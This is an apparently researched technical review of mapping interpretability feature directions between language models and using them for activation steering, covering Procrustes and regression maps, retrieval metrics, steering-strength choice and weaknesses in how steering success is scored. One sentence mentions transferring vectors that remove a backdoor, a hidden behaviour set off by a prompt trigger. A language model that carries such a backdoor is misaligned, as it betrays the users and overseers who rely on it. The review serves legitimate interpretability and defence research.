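Both rows have length 1, and they are perpendicular because 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The query for "dogs" is (0, 1, 0), which picks out the second column, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). The query for "chess" becomes (0.8, −0.6). The query for "London" becomes (0, 0), so adding it to the activations has no effect at any steering strength.

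The loss is hard to see in a mixed query. "Dogs and London" is (0, 1, 1), or (0, 0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1, and the map turns the scaled vector into (0.42, 0.57), which is the "dogs" direction at 71% of its length. The steered text would mention dogs and never London, and an engineer might wrongly blame the London feature's description.

Any map into a narrower layer has this problem. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 independent directions, and the smaller atlas has 16,384 features, so the map turns at least 12,288 independent combinations of those features into exactly zero.

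The Procrustes constraint also fixes the average loss. Each row of T has length 1, so the squares of all its entries add up to the number of rows. A column's squared length is the share of squared length that a query for that one feature keeps. On average this share is

(width of subject layer) / (number of atlas features) = 4,096 / 16,384 = 1/4

so a typical single-feature query arrives at about half its length. With the larger atlas of 65,536 features, the share is 1/16 and the typical length a quarter. For an MLP layer with 14,336 features and the smaller atlas, it is 7/8, so little is lost.

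This loss matters mainly when it is uneven, as in the example, where the map preserves chess and dogs but loses London. Rare concepts are probably more at risk, because features that are rarely active contribute little to M. If every feature lost the same amount, the engineer could double λ to compensate. The number of features is not itself a problem, since 16,384 directions can fit into 4,096 dimensions with a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.014 between any two. Gemma 2 2B itself represents all the atlas features in a residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

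Checking the length of s before steering takes little compute and can detect a lost concept. If the length is near zero, the map has removed almost all of the query. A short but nonzero s needs a larger λ, because Puri and colleagues don't restore its length before adding it. A normal length is no evidence that the direction is right, since a random matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 would also keep about half of a typical query's length.

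### Testing the map without generating text

Puri and colleagues tested the map in two ways that don't involve steering. The first test, which they call translation quality, ranks the held-out sentences twice for each atlas feature. One ranking orders them by the feature's activation in Gemma. For the other, a query for the feature is mapped into the subject model, and the sentences are ordered by how well the subject model's activations match the mapped query. If the map is good, the sentences that activate the atlas feature should be near the top of the second ranking.

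Two metrics measure the agreement. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence that activates the feature ranks above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than random. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. At each sentence that activates the feature, it takes the share of sentences up to and including that rank that activate the feature, then averages these shares. If such sentences are at ranks 1, 2 and 6, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, which average 0.83.

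For 100 randomly chosen atlas features, Procrustes reached an average precision of 0.36 to 0.49, depending on the subject model and layer. A random ranking scores 0.046, and no other method exceeded 0.24. GPT-2 scored 0.36, the scores of the three Qwen 2.5 models rose with size from 0.39 to 0.42, and Ministral 8B reached 0.49. In all three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 of 32 gave the best result.

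These scores are well above chance but far from 1. Even at 0.49, about half of the sentences near the top of a typical ranking don't activate the atlas feature. Some of them may still be about the right subject, because Gemma's SAE can miss a concept that is present, but they all count as errors in the test.

The second test, semantic retrieval, checks whether the map can find a particular feature in the subject model. It uses MLP features from layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that already had descriptions. For each feature, GPT-4o mini wrote 20 texts from the description. Puri and colleagues ran these texts through Gemma, averaged the atlas activations to make a query, mapped the query to Llama, and measured how high the right feature ranked.

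The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the right feature's rank. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. The mean predicted probability measures how clearly the right feature stands out from the others. It converts each feature's similarity into standard deviations from the average, turns these into probabilities that add up to 1, and reports the right feature's probability.

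The results for that layer with the smaller atlas are:

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Linear regression | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Covariance | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Procrustes | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

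Procrustes ranks the right feature first almost every time, and by a wide margin. A probability of 0.92 means the right feature's similarity is about nine standard deviations above the average. For Semantic Lens, a probability of 0.05 means it is three to four standard deviations above. Procrustes gives nearly the same results on the larger atlas, at 0.97 and 0.94.

Semantic Lens does much better at retrieval than at translation, probably because the retrieval queries resemble the rows of its map that they should match. Each row is an average of atlas activations over sentences that activate a subject feature, and the queries are averages of the same kind.

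Procrustes also achieved its near-perfect retrieval score under favourable conditions. Puri and colleagues kept only the 454 features whose descriptions scored above 0.75 on *FADE*'s activation-based measures and that responded most strongly to their own texts. The random scores match chance among those 454 alone (1/454 is 0.002), whereas the whole layer has 14,336 features, many of them harder to tell apart. The queries also came from example texts, so the result is weak evidence of how well queries built from atlas descriptions would work.

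### How much text the fit needs

Puri and colleagues repeated both tests for the same layer with maps fitted on fewer sentences:

| Sentences | Average precision, Procrustes | Average precision, regression | Reciprocal rank, Procrustes | Reciprocal rank, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
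| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 250,000 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 500,000 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Procrustes improves quickly up to 50,000 sentences and hardly at all after 100,000. It probably does poorly with 1,000 sentences because M then has at most 1,000 nonzero singular values, while the layer has 14,336 features. Most of the rotation is therefore arbitrary, since many different choices fit the data equally well. With 50,000 sentences, the data can determine the whole rotation.

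With more text, the reciprocal rank for covariance rises only from 0.12 to 0.16. Random error would shrink as the data grow, so the problem must be systematic. This fits the idea that a few strong shared patterns dominate the covariance.

Oddly, regression gets worse with more data. It ties with Procrustes on reciprocal rank at 10,000 sentences but is close to random at 500,000. The headline comparison of 0.97 with 0.03 therefore uses the sample size at which regression does worst. Puri and colleagues give no reason for the decline, so the explanation that follows is inference.

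*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses plain least squares with fewer samples than dimensions and finds a range in which extra samples make predictions worse. The error peaks when the two numbers are about equal, then falls. The atlas has 16,384 features, so the peak should come at around 16,000 sentences. This effect might explain small dips near that point, but not regression's collapse between 50,000 and 500,000 sentences, where the theory predicts improvement.

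Rare atlas features are a more likely cause. Suppose a feature is active in only 5 of 500,000 sentences. Its weight affects the regression's predictions only for those five, so the weight is fitted to their chance details and can be far larger than the weights of common features. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, the same feature would probably never be active, and a solver that keeps weights small would give it a weight of zero. A larger sample therefore includes more of these rare features. When Puri and colleagues then scale each row to length 1, the large weights fitted to chance shrink the useful ones.

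The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fit their maps between language models this way in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Within a single model, they solve a related problem by adding a constant to the diagonal of a covariance matrix that has no inverse because it was estimated from too few examples. If rare features are the cause here, refitting the regression on 500,000 sentences with a penalty should restore most of its retrieval score.

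Regression weights may also be the wrong quantity. They measure what an atlas feature adds to a prediction once all the others are known. If "dogs" and "pets" are nearly always active together, one of them can get most of the weight even though both are closely related to the subject feature. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, directions adjusted for covariance detected the concept better, but directions closer to the plain difference of averages steered better. If the weights are the wrong quantity, more data would improve regression's predictions but still leave it poor at translating between the models.

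### Strongest activation or average activation

Puri and colleagues also fitted maps on each feature's average activation in a sentence instead of its maximum. For Procrustes, this lowered average precision from 0.49 to 0.44 in layer 19 of Llama, from 0.42 to 0.35 in Qwen 3B and from 0.36 to 0.31 in GPT-2. Regression also got worse. Covariance, correlation and Semantic Lens improved. The largest gain was for Semantic Lens in Qwen 3B, from 0.16 to 0.26.

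Averaging weakens brief signals. An atlas feature with the value 9 on one token of a 30-token sentence and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.3, the same as a feature with the value 0.3 on every token. But averaging probably also reduces the effect of sentence length, since a longer sentence doesn't automatically raise a feature's average. That would explain why averaging helps methods that let strong shared patterns dominate and doesn't help Procrustes, which already gives all patterns equal weight. Procrustes had the highest average precision under both kinds of pooling, so the choice of method matters more than the choice of pooling.

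### Why a stiffer map can be better

Regression has more freedom than Procrustes, so it can always fit the sentences used for fitting at least as closely. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) show that a closer fit can still make a worse map in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used small language models, each trained on text in only one language. For each of 36 language pairs, they ran about 5,000 translated sentences through both models, fitted three kinds of map on 80% of the sentences and tested the maps on the rest. The models all have the same width, so the SVD formula is exact here.

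The affine map in their comparison is a ridge regression with a constant term, and the neural network has one hidden layer. Retrieval is the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour after mapping is their translation.

| Map | Retrieval | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 2.258 |
| Procrustes | 0.887 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 0.814 | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 0.809 | 0.456 |

The rotation finds the right translation most often, although its mapped activations are further from the true ones. When Zhou and colleagues made the search harder by adding the sentences used for fitting to it, the rotation's lead over the affine map grew from 7 to 11 percentage points.

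They hypothesize that retrieval depends on angles, which a rotation preserves. A flexible map reduces its error by shrinking dimensions that it can't predict well, and this distorts angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If a map shrinks the second dimension to a fifth, they become (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which are only 23 degrees apart, so two sentences with these vectors become easy to confuse. Steering would suffer in the same way, because directions for different concepts would move closer together.

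These results also help explain why regression collapsed in the atlas. With a penalty on large weights, the affine map does moderately worse than the rotation but doesn't collapse. This suggests that the atlas's regression collapsed because it lacked this penalty, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The best map depends on the task. Maiorca compared maps by using them to connect encoders, which turn images or texts into activations, to classifiers trained on other encoders' activations. Rotations and affine maps did about equally well, with the rotation ahead on a 100-class image task (0.71 to 0.68) and the affine map ahead on handwritten digits (0.94 to 0.91) and on classifying questions (0.82 to 0.79). Plain least squares did worse than both on all three tasks. Maiorca used about as many paired examples as there were dimensions, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear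 Regression* predicts that least squares does worst when those two numbers are close.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports that a rotation recovers 92% of the effect of the best ridge-regression map when steering between language models. The large gap between Procrustes and plain regression in the atlas tests is therefore a reason to avoid unpenalized regression, but it is much weaker evidence against flexible linear maps in general.

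## Steering with the mapped direction and measuring the effect

The map turns a concept query into s, a direction in the subject model's own coordinates. To steer, Puri and colleagues add a multiple of s to the activation h at the chosen layer, then scale the result back to the length that h had before. With ‖h‖ for the length of h, the formula is

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + λs) / ‖h + λs‖

Take h = (4, −3), which has length 5, and s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. They are perpendicular, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. With λ = 5,

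h + λs = (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1)

This vector has length 7.07. Multiplying it by 5/7.07 gives h′ = (4.95, 0.71), which has length 5 again. Its cosine similarity with s is now 0.71, so the push has turned the activation 45 degrees toward the concept.

The rescaling preserves the activation's length but not its content. As λ grows, h′ approaches (3, 4), which is s scaled to length 5, and the original activation's contribution to the direction of h′ shrinks toward zero.

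### What the rescaling changes

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested the same formula on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It computed directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from labelled examples. Plain addition and rescaled addition behaved very similarly at every steering strength.

This makes sense because both versions point in the same direction, and most transformers standardise the length of an activation before each part of a layer processes it. Length still matters indirectly, because later layers add their own outputs to the activation, and those outputs change a long activation less than a short one.

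Keeping the length fixed can do harm when the push is strong. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation to the same cosine similarity with the concept and varied only the length. At a similarity of 0.7, about the same as in the example above, letting activations grow by 20% cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. Success on the steering task changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

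The same λ also turns different tokens' vectors by different amounts. If h had the same direction but twice the length, (8, −6), λ = 5 would raise its cosine similarity with s from 0 to only 0.45. Aparin and Gaintseva see this as a reason to set the angle directly instead of λ.

### Choosing λ

A Procrustes map usually shortens the query, so λ must be larger to compensate. If s in the first example were (0.3, 0.4), λ = 5 would again give a similarity of 0.45, and the engineer would need λ = 10 to reach 0.71.

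The same λ can therefore steer the model more strongly toward some concepts than others. In their published examples, Puri and colleagues used λ = 50 for "dogs and cats" and "Reddit comments", 35 for "London" and 5 for "sleeping". The queries for "Reddit comments" and "sleeping" both have 14 equally weighted features, so the number of features can't explain the tenfold difference in λ. The mapped directions may differ in length, or the model may write about sleep more readily.

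An engineer could scale s to length 1 and express λ as a multiple of the typical activation length at that layer, which would make values of λ comparable across concepts. But if the map has lost nearly all of a concept, scaling up what remains would mostly amplify error.

Even with comparable units, the right strength is hard to predict. Suppose a model chooses between three words, and steering toward dogs changes their scores in proportion to the strength λ. The score for "the" stays at 4. "Pet" starts at 1 and gains 1 for each unit of λ, and "dog" starts at 0 and gains 2. The model converts scores to probabilities by taking e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of "dog" is 2% at λ = 0, 42% at λ = 2 and 94% at λ = 4, while the probability of "pet" goes from 5% to 16% and back to 5%. Raising λ from 2 to 4 therefore turns varied text about dogs into text that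 is mostly the word "dog".

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this happens in a simplified language model and found the same pattern in experiments on eleven real models. As λ increases, most words related to the concept become more likely and then less likely, while a few keep becoming more likely. The probability of the concept as a whole mostly follows an S-shaped curve. For small λ, the increase in the model's prediction error on general text is proportional to λ², so doubling λ makes that increase about four times as large.

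When the steering strength λ is very large, the output stops depending on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered toward joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". They recommend first finding the largest strength at which the text is still coherent. Below that limit, the engineer picks the strength at which the text expresses the concept most without losing more than a fixed amount of quality.

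### Choosing the layer

Activation vectors usually get longer in later layers because each layer adds to the running total, so a fixed λ is a smaller relative push there. Fewer layers also remain to process the push. Each layer needs its own map and λ.

The best layer also depends on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched over all layers and nine strengths, using up to 50 trials per concept. Many combinations of layer and strength worked well for some concepts, but for others a slight change in either made the result much worse. A test that uses one layer and one λ for every concept can therefore make a good direction look useless.

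Robertson and colleagues also shortened the search. They used labelled pairs of prompts to find the 15 layers where the differences within pairs pointed most consistently in the same direction, and searched only those. This cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average. Someone without labelled data for the subject model can't use this shortcut directly and has to try more layers.

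### How the experimenters score the effect

Puri and colleagues adapt the faithfulness score from *FADE*. If r(λ) is the share of outputs that express the concept at strength λ, then

faithfulness = the largest value of (r(λ) − r(0)) / (1 − r(0)) × 100 over all tested λ

Suppose that without steering, 2 of 32 outputs mention gardening. With steering, 8 do at λ = 10, 17 at λ = 20 and 11 at λ = 50. The best strength is 20, so the score is (17 − 2) / (32 − 2) × 100 = 50. The net gain of 15 on-topic outputs is half of the 30 that were off-topic without steering.

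GPT-4o mini labels each output 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is vague or partial, and 2 if it is clearly present. It rates every output three times, and Puri and colleagues use the median label, excluding outputs where it is 1.

Puri and colleagues use a second measure, the change in atlas activation, which doesn't need a judge. They run the generated text through Gemma and its SAE and check whether the features in the query have become more active. For example, if the four "dogs and cats" features average 0, 1, 0 and 3 on unsteered text and 4, 6, 2 and 8 on steered text, their mean rises from 1 to 5, so the change in atlas activation is 4.

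### What the experiment found

Puri and colleagues built ten queries from the atlas's feature descriptions, without example texts. The concepts were gardening, eating, video games, dogs and cats, driving and cars, smart devices, science fiction and fantasy, dreams and imagination, health and well-being, and Reddit comments. They steered 50-token continuations of 32 short prompts at ten strengths from 1 to 100. The prompts were deliberately mixed and included "Once upon a time", "French cuisine", "Ugh,", a fragment of German and a line of program code.

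GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B both scored about 24. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 27 and 55 when steered at a single layer. Steering several Llama layers at once raised the score to 85, compared with 1.6 for random directions. Queries assembled from descriptions in one model can therefore strongly affect what another model writes about.

The advantage of steering several layers may arise because each layer's direction comes from its own map, so errors in one map needn't appear in the others. Repeating the push also makes it harder for later layers to cancel it. A larger total push probably isn't the only reason, because Puri and colleagues could also have increased the push at one layer by raising λ.

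Steered text can be quite readable. Given a prompt saying it had a joke ready, the unsteered Llama model produced one about a scarecrow. With the "dogs and cats" direction, the joke was about a cat that joined a band to be a "purr-cussionist". With the "London" direction, it was about why a Londoner had brought a ladder to a party. The "Reddit comments" direction worked less well. The output began "Why comment on this post?" and then repeated that the model wasn't sure it understood the joke.

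The scores depend heavily on how the experiment is set up. In an earlier version of the paper, Puri and colleagues used 16 prompts, 100-token continuations and only three positive strengths (1, 10 and 50). Steering several layers together scored 31 for the base Llama model and 42 for the instruction-tuned one. Among single layers, only layer 30 had a clear effect, scoring 33 for the base model and 31 for the instruction-tuned one, while the four earlier layers scored below 9.

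The coarser choice of strengths may explain much of the difference. If a layer responds best at λ = 4 or λ = 20, a search over 1, 10 and 50 misses the peak, which fits Robertson and colleagues' finding of narrow peaks. But the two versions differ in several ways, so this is only a guess. In any case, the earlier conclusion that steering works mainly in the last layers no longer holds.

### Why the scores may be too high

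The faithfulness formula uses the best λ, chosen from the same outputs that produce the score. Some strengths look better than others by chance alone, so choosing the best one tends to inflate the score. This is probably why random directions score slightly above zero. The bias is likely to be larger for directions that work, because chance has more influence when about half of the outputs are on topic. It can't explain a score of 85, but it could easily explain differences of a few points between methods.

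Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, avoided this problem in an otherwise similar test. They also generated continuations of up to 50 tokens from 16 neutral openings at 14 strengths. But they split the openings into five groups, chose λ on four and scored the result on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. This procedure matches the situation of an engineer who has to fix λ before seeing new prompts.

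The lack of a fluency score is a bigger problem. One worked example in the instructions for GPT-4o mini is "Paris, Texas, USA" followed by a long list of years, and its correct label for the topic "Paris" is given as 2. A broken output can therefore count as a full success if it names the topic, so a model that wrote only "dog dog dog" could get a perfect score for "dogs and cats". This matters because the tested strengths go up to 100, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that very strong steering makes models produce little except words related to the concept.

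Shafran and Geva instead combine a concept score and a fluency score in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × concept × fluency / (concept + fluency)

An output with a concept score of 1 and a fluency score of 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. Under this rule, raising λ stops improving the score once the text starts becoming incoherent.

They also found a limit on what fluent steering can do. As long as fluency stayed at 0.8 or above, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words that were already among the top 2.5% of candidates. To explain this, they split the effect of a small push into three factors:

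change in concept probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's word scores. Alignment is how well those changes favour the concept's words over other words. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the concept's words already have. It is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and about 0.01 when P is 0.01%. In the tests, low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95% and low capacity reduced it by 84%. Low alignment could even make the concept less likely.

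The prompt therefore matters as much as the direction. A small push should be enough to get a word about eating after "French cuisine", but almost any word about gardening is very unlikely after a line of program code. A topic can still build up over 50 tokens, since one word about plants makes the next more likely, so a score of 85 on mixed prompts doesn't prove that the text was broken. But the score is high enough that we need a fluency score to interpret it.

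Excluding vague outputs can raise the score further. Suppose 8 of 32 outputs clearly express the concept, 16 do so vaguely and 8 not at all. The score is 8 out of 16, or 50%, if the vague outputs are excluded, but 8 out of 32, or 25%, if they count as failures. Excluding them could therefore make steering that mostly produces weak hints of a concept look much more successful than it is.

The change in atlas activation isn't an independent check, because the same features define the query and measure the result. If a feature's description is wrong, steering may reproduce whatever the feature responds to, and the measure will rise anyway. Puri and colleagues also leave out layers and queries where steering had no effect, which raises the average. The judge is more independent, since it is given only the topic's name and the text.

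### Comparison with native steering vectors

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the score of an ordinary steering vector. Puri and colleagues made this comparison for the same ten concepts in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts about each concept. The ordinary, or native, vector for a concept is the average of Llama's activations at the last token of its texts, minus the average for the other nine concepts' texts. Puri and colleagues computed the same kind of difference in the atlas and mapped it to Llama with each of their methods.

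| Layer | Native | Procrustes | Correlation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

On average, the Procrustes vectors score 5.6 points lower than the native ones and keep about 85% of their effect. The other maps do far worse, and plain regression never scores above 7. The choice of map therefore matters for steering as well as for the sentence tests in the previous section.

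However, the average makes the gap look smaller than it would be in practice, because it gives equal weight to layer 3, where neither kind of vector works well. An engineer would choose the best layer for each kind. Native vectors score 51.1 at layer 19 and mapped vectors score 38.4 at layer 12, a gap of 12.7 points. The map had ranked sentences best at layer 19, but mapped vectors steered best at layer 12, so a good result on the ranking test doesn't show which layer is best for steering.

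The two measures can also disagree. At layer 12, the mapped vectors raised the atlas features by 1.37 and the native vectors by 1.03, but the judge found the native vectors clearly more effective. A bias in the atlas measure towards directions that come from the atlas would explain this. However, the native vectors did better on both measures at layers 19 and 25, so any such bias isn't strong enough to decide every comparison.

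The mapped and native vectors in this comparison both came from the same labelled synthetic texts, processed by Gemma for the mapped vectors and by Llama for the native ones. The 5.6-point gap therefore reflects only the loss from using the atlas and the map, and excludes any further loss from relying on feature descriptions.

The description-based queries scored 27 to 55 on single Llama layers, similar to the native vectors' 17 to 51. This is encouraging, but the scores come from separate experiments. A proper test would compare both kinds of query and the native vectors on the same prompts, layers and strengths, and choose λ using prompts excluded from the score.

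### Topics, behaviours and prompts

Nine of the ten concepts are topics, and the tenth, "Reddit comments", is closer to a style. None is a behaviour such as honesty or willingness to accept correction. Behaviours are harder to score, because a shift toward honesty can't be detected from a single word the way a shift toward gardening can.

Strong pushes are also less likely to work for behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* tested personas at strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the intended trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Incoherent text can still mention a topic such as dogs but can't really display a personality, so high scores for topics are weak evidence that mapped directions would work for behaviours.

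Puri and colleagues also score steering only when it pushes toward a concept, but many practical uses involve reducing one, such as toxicity. Removing a concept means subtracting only the part of the activation that lies along s, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0. A negative λ can instead push the activation in the opposite direction, which the model may treat as a different concept. In the first example, the activation (4, −3) contains none of the concept, but λ = −5 turns it to (0.71, −4.95), with a cosine similarity of −0.71. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats adding and removing a concept as rotations by different angles in the same plane. This replaces the choice of λ with a choice of angle, which still has to suit the task.

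The experiment also doesn't compare steering with prompting, the obvious alternative for an instruction-tuned model. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) makes this comparison in a test with seven kinds of question as targets. Prompting did relatively well on two, while steering did better on the other five. The test also tracked fluency and formatting because both got worse as steering strength rose.

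That result may not carry over to Puri and colleagues' ten topics. An instruction-tuned Llama model asked to write about gardening will almost always do so fluently, without an atlas or a map. Steering would be more useful for concepts that are hard to describe in a prompt, or for models that don't follow instructions.

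## How well directions transfer between models in other studies

Puri and colleagues' mapped vectors kept about 85% of the effect of the subject model's own vectors, but they tested only one subject model, one atlas and ten concepts. Other researchers have moved directions between more than a hundred pairs of models, usually by mapping them straight from a source model into the subject model, without an atlas. Their results range from almost no effect to slightly more than that of the subject model's own vector.

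### Early transfers

In *Cross-Model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), Huang and colleagues used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between language models, and found that vectors from small models could steer larger ones. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues transferred vectors that remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off.

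In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps in both directions between two models of the same family, so that each map roughly undid the other. They used these maps to transfer SAEs, steering vectors and probes between the models. A probe is a direction used to detect a concept rather than produce it. Multiplying a probe with an activation number by number and adding up the results gives a score, and a high score means the concept is probably present.

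These studies left it unclear how much worse a direction works after it is transferred to another model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, point out that Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on data from the task itself and used models with at most 3 billion parameters. Sadeghi and Becker note that Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which of the two transfers better.

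### Comparing vectors at equal disturbance

One vector can look better than another simply because it pushes harder. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by comparing vectors at the same disturbance of unrelated text. They take 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences and measure how much steering changes the model's prediction of the next token. If p is a token's probability without steering and p′ its probability with steering, then

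disturbance of one sentence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / p′)

K = average disturbance over the 200 sentences

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if steering changes nothing. Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 50% each, and steering shifts them to 53% and 47%. The disturbance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.53) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.47), or about 0.0018.

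Sadeghi and Becker set limits for K between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept, so they compare directions under very weak steering. They steer with each direction at six strengths and interpolate to find its effect at the limit.

Giving vectors the same K prevents one from outperforming another only because it is larger, which the search for the best λ in the atlas experiment did not prevent. But K covers only the next token after a neutral sentence, so two vectors with the same K could still disturb a long answer to different degrees.

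Sadeghi and Becker ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer just before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap in log-probability between the true answer to a question and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from eight negative words to eight positive ones.

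### Why the best detector can steer badly

Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, and the length of the statement adds the same amount, L, to each of the first two numbers. A true statement then gives (1 + L, L) and a false one gives (L, L). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1).

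The average difference between true and false statements, however, is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would push toward truth but also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with truth. The detector needs that number to cancel the effect of length, but changing it during steering only adds disturbance.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹ d

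Here d is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. A small constant c gives a direction that corrects for this variation, and a large c gives almost the same direction as d. If L has a variance of 1 in the example, the formula gives the direction (1 + c, −1). This is (2, −1) for c = 1, and for c = 100 it points almost the same way as (1, 0).

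Detection worked best when c was about one to three times the average variance of the activation's numbers. A randomly chosen text with the concept then scored higher than one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain difference d. Steering worked best when c was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which puts the direction much closer to d. In a further test on ten layers per model, steering again worked better with directions closer to d in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

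Using the wrong direction can make steering much weaker. For truthfulness, a good detector moved the answer gap only 21 to 64% as much as d did at the same disturbance. For sentiment, the detector and d at first seemed to steer about equally well, but the detector had been built from long passages, while steering used only their first 24 words. When Sadeghi and Becker built the detector from the same short texts, its effect fell to 22 to 54% of d's.

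A direction can also steer a model well even if it detects the concept poorly. In Gemma, the plain difference for truthfulness detects true answers only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it has a clear effect when used to steer the model.

This may also be why the best layer for ranking sentences in the atlas tests wasn't the best for steering, since ranking sentences against a mapped query is a detection test.

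### Moving probes and steering vectors

A probe and a steering vector also need different conversions. Suppose the subject model's first number is ten times the source model's, and the second number is the same in both. A steering vector of (1, 1) in the source model then becomes (10, 1) in the subject model. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because the larger first number needs a smaller weight to give the same score. A rotation changes no scales, so it converts probes and steering vectors the same way.

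Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge regression maps in both directions on 12,800 neutral texts, half of them complete Wikipedia sentences and half the first halves of those sentences. They converted steering vectors with the map from source to subject, and probes with the transpose of the reverse map. Gemma's truthfulness vector had 62% of the effect of Llama's own vector when they converted it with the map for steering vectors, and −13% when they used the one for probes.

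They scored a mapped probe by dividing its performance above chance by that of the subject model's own probe. If the subject model's probe is right 96% of the time and the mapped one 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50), or 87%. For steering, they divided the effect of the mapped difference vector by the effect of the subject model's own vector, measuring both at the same disturbance.

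Three models give six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, gives twelve comparisons. Mapped probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance above chance. Mapped steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect (44 to 69% for truthfulness, 65 to 93% for sentiment) and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. A third concept, not knowing the answer to a question, followed the same pattern. Mapped probes kept 89 to 96% of their performance above chance. On questions the subject model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, mapped steering vectors produced 30 to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the model's own vector produced.

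This evidence is weak by the rule Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. They counted a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and one below 50% as weak. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the two thresholds. Two showed strong transfer of both the probe and the steering vector, and one showed strong transfer of the probe but weak transfer of the steering vector. The twelve comparisons also overlap heavily, since each model appears in eight of them.

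The gap between probes and steering is partly due to the ceiling on the scale used to score probes. A probe that is right at least 96% of the time can lose a third of its separation between the two kinds of text and still keep about 85% of its performance above chance. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Some of the lost steering effect may also come from the maps rather than from real differences between the models, because the maps explained 48 to 70% of the variation in new neutral text but only 13 to 47% in texts about the concepts.

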